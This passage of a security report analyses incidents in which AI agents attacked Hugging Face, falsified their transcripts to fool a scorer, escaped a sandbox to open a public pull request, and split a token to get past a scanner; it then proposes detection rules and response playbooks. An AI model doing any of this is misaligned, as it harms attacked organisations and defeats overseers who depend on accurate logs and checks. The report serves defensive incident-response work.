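Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it detected the compromise by correlating signals from a system in which a language model triages security telemetry. It doesn't name the signals or give a false-positive rate, so the case can't be compared with Canale's measurements of language-model triage.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gave a less flattering account. According to a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of security software, including the SIEM, had produced signals. But nobody had raised the severity of the alerts as they should have, and the signals were not combined while the attack was under way. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation worked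 but came late. The main problem at Hugging Face was therefore that nobody acted on an alert in time.

Some of the early signals were probably records of blocked attempts. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security vendor Kaspersky, reports that over several days Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts to make its servers fetch forbidden addresses, and that nobody reacted. It adds that SIEMs often classify such events as purely informational. That is reasonable for a single failed attempt, but an agent keeps trying variations until one works, so a separate rule should track the number of blocked attempts from each source.

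Timing made things worse. The reconstructed actions break down by day as follows, in noze's summary:

| Day in July | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | 21% |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | 6% |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | 44% |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | 22% |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | 6% |

About two thirds of the activity fell on the weekend, and on Saturday the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

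The total of about 17,600 actions comes from records investigators recovered afterwards, not from what the SIEM received at the time. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, explains that Hugging Face combined its own logs with the agents' logs from a machine outside its network. More than a quarter of the actions came on Thursday and Friday, before the agents obtained anything from Hugging Face's production systems. A larger log store at Hugging Face would not have contained all the actions.

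Even the records Hugging Face did have were hard to read. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after reproducing the agents' encoding. They used language models to rebuild the timeline, which Hugging Face says took hours instead of days. Hugging Face first tried hosted models, but they refused to process the attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. A company that plans to use a model for this work should test it on a sample of hostile logs beforehand.

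### How long detection took

Hugging Face has not said exactly when it first detected the incident, but the published times give a range. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 universal time on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, so detection took less than 58 hours. The disclosure of Thursday 16 July dates the detection to "earlier this week". If Hugging Face noticed on Monday, detection took at least 43 hours.

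| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First reconstructed action, 9 July, 02:28 | Hugging Face cuts access, by 13 July, 14:14 | Up to 4.5 days |
| First data from Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | Probably 43 to 58 hours |
| First data from Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8.3 days |
| Agents reach the internet after the rebuild, 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI's alert | 11.5 days |

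The first row is a poor measure of Hugging Face's performance, since the agents spent part of that time in OpenAI's sandbox and on the outside machine. The second row is fairer, although Hugging Face may have been able to notice sooner from blocked attempts. For OpenAI, the count could start much earlier, on 12 May, when its agents posted their first message in Artifactory. That was about ten weeks before the full response.

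Hugging Face found the intrusion about six days before OpenAI did, although OpenAI owned the agents and could read their reasoning. OpenAI then needed evidence from Hugging Face, as well as its own monitoring, to connect the agents to the intrusion.

### Elastic's mapping and other claims made in hindsight

After the incident, Elastic matched each stage of the attack to rules that its customers can already switch on, listing about 50. Two resemble the IP rules earlier in this report. One fires when a cloud access token is used from several IP addresses, and the other when a machine's cloud identity is used from a new network. As in the case of the developer's Mac, Elastic favours rules that detect outcomes, such as access to credentials or contact with an unusual server.

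Elastic worked from public accounts of the attack and did not test the rules on the real logs. It doesn't claim complete coverage. It also replayed the incident with mock data through Attack Discovery, its tool for grouping alerts with a language model. The replay shows that the tool can assemble alerts into a coherent account when someone has built the data around that account, but not whether the rules would have fired on Hugging Face's machines or how many other alerts would have appeared alongside them.

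Hugging Face's existing tools had already produced signals, so the number of other alerts matters a great deal. Adding another 50 rules might have increased the number of signals the company overlooked.

Elastic also passes on several signs that Hugging Face's responders associated with an agent:

- repeats of actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds apart
- a skilled step followed by a malformed or pointless command
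- search terms that revealed the name of the benchmark

These signs could help an analyst tell whether a person or an agent is using a suspicious account. Elastic suggests treating them as context for other alerts, which seems right because a harmless coding agent also repeats itself and mistypes commands.

OpenAI also says, in hindsight, that its current monitoring, in which a model reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It ran its "auto-review" system, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen, on records from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is better evidence than a replay of mock data, because the records were real. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or a false-positive rate, and it knew what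 the agents had done when it chose what to test.

### Agents that edited their own records

All of these reconstructions depend on logs, and some of the agents tried to falsify theirs. They believed that the ExploitGym scorer would read their transcripts (the record of each agent's reasoning and commands) and disqualify them for cheating. METR found that they had developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one the agent had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. If that share applies to the whole set of about 1,300, roughly 90 transcripts were unreliable in places.

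OpenAI's account of the same behaviour is more reassuring. It says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human reviewers. The two findings may refer to different copies of the record. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so nobody outside OpenAI has publicly resolved the discrepancy.

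METR's data also omitted a small part of the agents' communication and activity, and METR had to reconstruct some of the timestamps. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. These problems weaken any claim that depends on one command in one transcript, but they don't undermine the evidence for the main events, since OpenAI and Hugging Face each found traces of them.

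A SIEM's safest response is to compare an agent's transcript with a record that the agent can't edit. In Dana's case, that could be GitHub's audit log or the system calls on the company server. A command that appears in only one of the two should raise an alert. The comparison works only if the agent can't reach the system that stores the second record. OpenAI's agents came close to reaching such a system on 19 July, when they obtained credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

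### An unwanted pull request on public GitHub

The incident most similar to Dana's unexpected push involved another OpenAI model, which attacked no one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then opened pull request 287 in the contest's public repository.

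OpenAI says that it was monitoring the model's limited internal use and that it "quickly closed" the pull request, but it doesn't say whether an alert, an employee or an outsider drew attention to it. The case therefore can't count as a success for any detection rule. The closure also came too late to withdraw the result, because other contestants had already read the pull request, and six later record submissions cited it.

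A rule for unusual commits might not have helped. Rule 5 fires on pushes outside an agent's approved repositories, but only if they appear in the company's own audit log. GitHub may have recorded this activity only for the contest's repository or for an outside account, and OpenAI's SIEM would not have received those logs. Tracking commit frequency would not have helped either, because the model opened only one pull request. The better evidence was inside the sandbox, where the model spent an hour looking for a way out and then connected to GitHub.

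The model's instructions would also have helped an analyst. The agent exceeded its task while following written instructions, and no outsider was involved. Only a record of both sets of instructions, including the order to use Slack, would show that the pull request was a mistake.

The same disclosure includes an example of an agent evading a fixed-pattern rule. A scanner had blocked a command because it contained an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them when the program ran, so the scanner could not detect the whole token. The model wrote in its reasoning that it did this to get past the scanner. OpenAI has since added a monitor that follows the whole session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only ones that the company judged minor. OpenAI gives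 no figures for this either.

### A few self-reported cases

One well-documented case is enough to show that skilled responders can receive a correct alert, trace it to the right agents and still let them continue. It also shows that a victim's SIEM can hold several relevant signals for two days without anyone connecting them. A company reviewing its own procedures can look for both problems without knowing how common they are.

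The cases don't provide the rates needed for a detection rule. OpenAI has not said how many port-sweep alerts its security tests raised in the months before 27 June. Letting the run continue was an understandable habit if there were hundreds and all the others were harmless, but careless if there were only two. Without this number, nobody can calculate the precision of the 19 July alert either, which may have come from a rule that fires every day.

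The published cases are also a selected sample, so their delays are likely to be a poor guide to delays in general. OpenAI and Hugging Face published long accounts because the incident was severe and involved two companies. Companies will rarely publish a report about an agent that changes one setting in the wrong repository, and they can't report an incident that nobody detects.

The agents were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test and trained the main model to be highly persistent. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its coding product, Codex, could reduce the tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its original level. Ordinary coding agents probably attack outside systems far less often, but even a small rate could matter across millions of sessions.

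Outside evidence confirms parts of OpenAI's account. SC Media reported that a threat-intelligence service had recorded 544 files that the agents placed in two public repositories between 17:01 on 11 July and 01:38 on 12 July, which fits OpenAI's timeline. METR's researchers read the agents' messages and transcripts during six days on OpenAI's premises, but their remit excluded OpenAI's investigation, the earlier incidents in training and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI is still the only public source for the sequence of alerts and the decisions that followed them.

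## Automated response when the account belongs to an agent

On 19 July, more than five hours passed between OpenAI's alert and the first runs being stopped. SOAR can shorten such a delay by starting a playbook as soon as an alert arrives. However, the ready-made playbooks for suspicious activity are designed for accounts used by people, and several of their steps fail when an agent is using the account.

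### A standard playbook, step by step

*Prompt Okta user* is a playbook for Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, and for Okta, a service employees use to log in to their company's software. It looks up the account and sends the user a Teams message asking whether they were responsible for the activity. If the user says yes, the playbook closes the incident. If not, it ends the user's Okta sessions, sends a link for resetting the password and notifies the security team.

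Palo Alto Networks' *Impossible Traveler Response* handles logins from places too far apart for the user to have travelled between them in time. It checks the IP addresses, contacts the user's manager about the logins, and can open a ticket. It also lets analysts block addresses, disable the user or clear sessions. Automatic containment is off by default.

Suppose Dana's company runs a mixture of the two after the 3 a.m. push to `deploy-config`, which the agent made with Dana's own token.

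The enrichment step finds Dana's name, her department and the address of the office proxy, all of which look normal. Unless the playbook also checks the agent register and the list of running sessions, nothing shows that an agent was at work. Blocking the proxy's address would cut off the whole office.

The Teams message asking Dana whether she recognises the activity goes unanswered at 3 a.m., and either answer at nine could trigger the wrong response. If she recognises her nightly agent and says yes, the playbook closes the incident, even if a hostile bug report misled the agent. If she says no because she was asleep, the playbook responds as if her account had been stolen. Microsoft also offers a playbook that blocks a user who rejects the activity by email, so answering no truthfully could lock her out. Her manager probably knows even less about what the agent was supposed to do.

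Splunk's *Require user input using the Prompt block* explains that a playbook can address a question to whoever started it, but if automation started the playbook, the step fails and SOAR sends nothing. The playbook should instead address the question to the agent's owner by name, with an on-call role as a fallback.

Resetting Dana's password probably leaves the token working. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* lists the events that end a token, and a password change is not among them. GitHub's *Preventing unauthorized access* tells users to review their SSH keys, deploy keys and authorised apps after changing their password, which also suggests that these survive the change.

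Ending an Okta session leaves a similar gap, because a GitHub token is a separate credential. Even within one company's products, ending access can be slow. According to CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens CM0077* (2025), a Microsoft 365 access token can't be revoked and lasts an hour by default. Revoking the refresh token only prevents the user or thief from getting a new access token.

Disabling Dana's account would stop the agent but also lock Dana out. Since June 2026, enterprise owners have had the less drastic option of revoking all of one user's credentials at once, according to GitHub's *Self service credential revocation for incident response* (2026). This still breaks every script that uses those credentials, and GitHub's *Revoking your credentials* warns that users who revoke their own can't undo it.

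Opening a ticket works as well for an agent as for a person. However, Rule 5 treats an open ticket as a possible explanation for a push, so the SIEM has to exclude incident tickets from that check.

### Which credentials a company can revoke

The right way to stop an agent depends on its type of credential. The table is based on GitHub's reference for use during incidents.

| Credential | Lifetime | Ways to stop it | Limitation |
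|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Long-lived | Its owner deletes it, or anyone who has the token submits it to GitHub for revocation | Organisation owners can't see individual tokens |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Up to a year, or no expiry | An organisation owner revokes its access | SSH keys created with the token keep working |
| App token acting for a user | 8 hours by default | The user withdraws the app's authorisation, or an owner suspends the app | Suspending the app affects everyone who uses it |
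| App installation token | 1 hour | The app's owner revokes it, or an organisation owner uninstalls the app | Revoking a user's credentials doesn't affect it |
| Token for an automated job | Length of the job | An administrator disables automated jobs in the repository | No manual revocation |

Companies that use single sign-on, where employees log in through the company's identity system, can also withdraw a classic token's authorisation for an organisation. The token then stops working for that organisation's protected resources but remains valid elsewhere.

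If Dana's agent has a classic token and the company doesn't use single sign-on, the playbook can't revoke the token from the audit log alone. The log contains the token's hash, which identifies the token, but GitHub's revocation service needs the token itself. The agent register should therefore record where the company stores each token, and SOAR needs permission to read it there. Fine-grained tokens avoid this problem because an organisation owner can select one from a list and revoke it. To automate that step, SOAR has to connect as a GitHub App, according to GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization*.

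Larger actions are much harder to recover from. GitHub's *Revoke authorizations or tokens* warns that revoking every member's credentials is likely to break automations and could take months of work to reverse. It also leaves app installation tokens and the tokens of automated jobs working, so an agent using one could continue while every developer is locked out.

### A playbook for an agent

The playbook below is for an agent that has its own token and an entry in the register. If the agent shares Dana's token, step 3 also breaks anything else she uses that token for.

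```
PLAYBOOK: Agent acting outside its task

TRIGGER       high-severity alert from Rule 1 or Rule 5

1  Identify   find hashed_token in the register: owner, task,
              approved repositories, server
2  Pause      freeze the run and every program it started;
              switch off its schedule and other triggers
3  Revoke     revoke this agent's token only
4  Hold       block merges from its branches;
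              stop deployments that contain its pushes
5  Preserve   copy prompts, tool calls, system calls,
              the working folder and the push records
6  Review     check all pushes since the last known good state,
              plus new keys, webhooks and exposed secrets
7  Restore    issue a narrower token, update the register,
              release the hold, restart the task

AUTOMATIC     steps 1, 2, 4 and 5
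              step 3 if someone may have stolen the token
BY A PERSON   steps 6 and 7, and step 3 in other cases
```

Identifying the owner takes seconds if the register is current. The message to Dana should ask whether she assigned any work in `deploy-config`, since she can answer that even though she was asleep during the push.

SOAR should pause an agent before revoking its access, because an agent that loses access may look for a workaround, as Codex did when Sophos blocked its first download tool. On a company server, SOAR can freeze the agent's processes and keep their memory for the analyst. It also has to freeze any programs the agent left running in the background. With a hosted agent, the company depends on the provider's stop button and should test whether stopping a session deletes its records.

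Pausing the agent doesn't stop a thief who uses its token from another machine. If no agent session was running at the time of the push, or the push came from an unapproved network, the playbook should revoke the token immediately. A running session doesn't rule out theft, so the analyst still needs to check whether the server's own records contain a matching push.

The hold on merges keeps the agent's work from reaching other branches until someone has reviewed it. GitHub can require a named check to pass before a merge, and SOAR can make that check fail for the agent's branches, whose names it has to get from webhooks. A push directly to the branch that feeds the live servers needs no merge, so the same step also stops deployments.

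On 5 July, OpenAI took its compromised package store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Two weeks later, agents in a different run found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a part of the store anyone could read, and used them to create a new administrator credential. So if a run could read other secrets, the company has to replace those as well as revoke the known token.

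For the review, each repository's last known good state is the latest commit that a person checked before the run began. The analyst should search for the token's hash across all repositories and use the server's push times instead of the commit dates, which the agent controls. GitHub's advice for a compromised account also covers new deploy keys and webhooks, either of which could give someone continued access to the code. Undoing bad changes with new commits instead of rewriting history preserves the evidence.

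This review may take longer than the other steps combined. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by the monitoring company WanAware in which about 90% of IT leaders were confident they could find a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to know within minutes how much it had affected.

### How much an agent does while people decide

An agent that pushes 18 times an hour can push nine more times while the playbook waits 30 minutes for Dana to reply.

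| Delay | Example | Further pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | The SIEM's next scheduled search | 1 or 2 |
| 30 minutes | One unanswered message to the owner | 9 |
| 1 hour | A copied installation token expires | 18 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | OpenAI's delay on 19 July | 100 |
| 6 hours | An alert at 3 a.m. waits until nine | 108 |

Pushes are slow compared with what an agent can do elsewhere. On the busiest day at Hugging Face, the agents averaged an action every 11 seconds, or about 160 in half an hour. Only a required review beforehand helps with a push that goes live immediately.

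After the July incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The two periods could add up to an hour, enough time for 18 pushes in the example.

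OpenAI expects people to pause the work, and is still developing the system that would end an evaluation when nobody answers a page. It is also working on tools to stop runs by agent, task or type of work, and on rules for who may pause activity and who may approve a restart. The news site CyberScoop reported that unresolved issues "will automatically pause the work", which is stronger than OpenAI's own wording.

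The most useful part of the commitment is probably the default. Responders let an evaluation continue on 27 June because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new policy would have required a good reason to continue.

### Automatic blocking or human approval?

Automatic blocking is worth it when the harm it prevents outweighs the harmless work it interrupts:

```
block automatically if  p * H > (1 - p) * C

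p = precision of the alert
H = harm avoided by acting now instead of after a person's review
C = cost of interrupting harmless work
```

At 2% precision, blocking interrupts 49 harmless runs for every harmful one, while at 60% it interrupts two harmless runs for every three harmful ones. The table applies these ratios to three responses, using assumed figures for lost working time.

| Response | Cost of one mistake | Break-even harm at 2% precision | Break-even harm at 60% precision |
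|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent briefly | 5 minutes | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| Revoke the agent's token | 30 minutes | 25 hours | 20 minutes |
| Disable the developer's account | 3 hours | 147 hours | 2 hours |

At the 4.8 false alerts a day in the base-rate example, developers would lose more than 14 hours a day if accounts were disabled automatically. Pausing agents instead would reduce the loss to 24 minutes, provided that someone reviews each alert quickly. A longer pause at night usually does little harm, since nobody is waiting for the work. But some tasks, such as moving a database between servers, are unsafe to interrupt, and the register should record this.

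Jared Phipps of JetStream Security told IT Brew that stopping a whole system over one agent is like closing a factory because one machine has a fault. He also said that rogue agents are more often stuck in a wasteful loop than carrying out an attack. His company sells controls for agents, so he has a commercial interest, but the costs described above also support his view.

Human approval avoids most of the interruptions but delays the response. Companies are split on which to use. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, in which 11% said they automatically block an agent that steps outside its job, 38% wait for a person to approve the action and 24% only log it.

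Security vendors now sell both options. CrowdStrike (2026) says that customers of its SOAR product can set how independently each agent or workflow acts, from requiring human approval to full autonomy. An agent that tries to use a sensitive tool pauses until an analyst approves or rejects the request. Analysts can also stop an agent mid-task, but this feature covers agents on CrowdStrike's own platforms, so it wouldn't help with Dana's agent.

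CrowdStrike's "AI Kill Switch" is meant for other companies' agents. According to CrowdStrike, it stops the agent, prevents it from starting again on the chosen machines and cuts off its access to the company network. An administrator has to trigger it, so the response still has to wait for that person's decision. At launch it worked only at a gateway that carries traffic between agents and AI models, and support on the computers themselves was due "soon". Cutting off the model should prevent the agent from making new decisions, but a script it has already started might keep running.

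CrowdStrike also offers hooks, which are checks that run inside an agent such as Claude Code or Codex and can block an action before it happens. The company says that hooks alone can't catch every action (CrowdStrike, 2026). All of these claims come from vendor press releases, which don't include false-positive rates or measurements of how long it took to stop an agent after an alert.

### Graded responses

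A company can automate the responses that are easy to undo and leave the rest to people.

| Evidence | Automatic response | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual cadence alone | Store the result and tell the owner | Nothing to undo |
| A push outside the approved repositories | Hold merges from the agent's branches | Release the hold |
| The same, with a change to deployment settings | Pause the run and hold deployments | Resume the run |
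| The agent's token on an unapproved network, or in use with no session running | Revoke the token | Issue a new token |
| Signs that someone also has the developer's credentials | Page a manager, who decides whether to disable the account | New credentials for everything the developer uses |

When an agent runs on a hosted provider's shared IP range, pausing the agent for a quick check makes more sense than immediately revoking its access, because the provider may have added addresses.

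If nobody answers within 30 minutes, the response should escalate from holding merges to pausing the run, and the run should stay paused until someone reviews it. Otherwise an agent that misbehaves at 3 a.m. gets a milder response than one that misbehaves at noon.

There is little direct evidence that graded responses work, and no public trial seems to compare them with automatic blocking or with requiring approval for every action. Canale's simulation offers some indirect support, since language models missed fewer attacks when a fixed policy limited which alerts they could close. But he tested decisions about closing alerts, not about stopping agents. The July incident shows that relying entirely on the judgement of on-call staff can fail, which supports automating the first pause but doesn't show where to set the other thresholds.

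A company can collect its own evidence with a drill. Someone uses a registered test agent to push a harmless file to a repository outside the agent's list, then records how long the alert, the pause and the revocation take. Trying the token again afterwards shows whether the revocation worked. The same test account can be used to check whether a password reset also disables the token. Someone resets the password without revoking the token, then tries another push.
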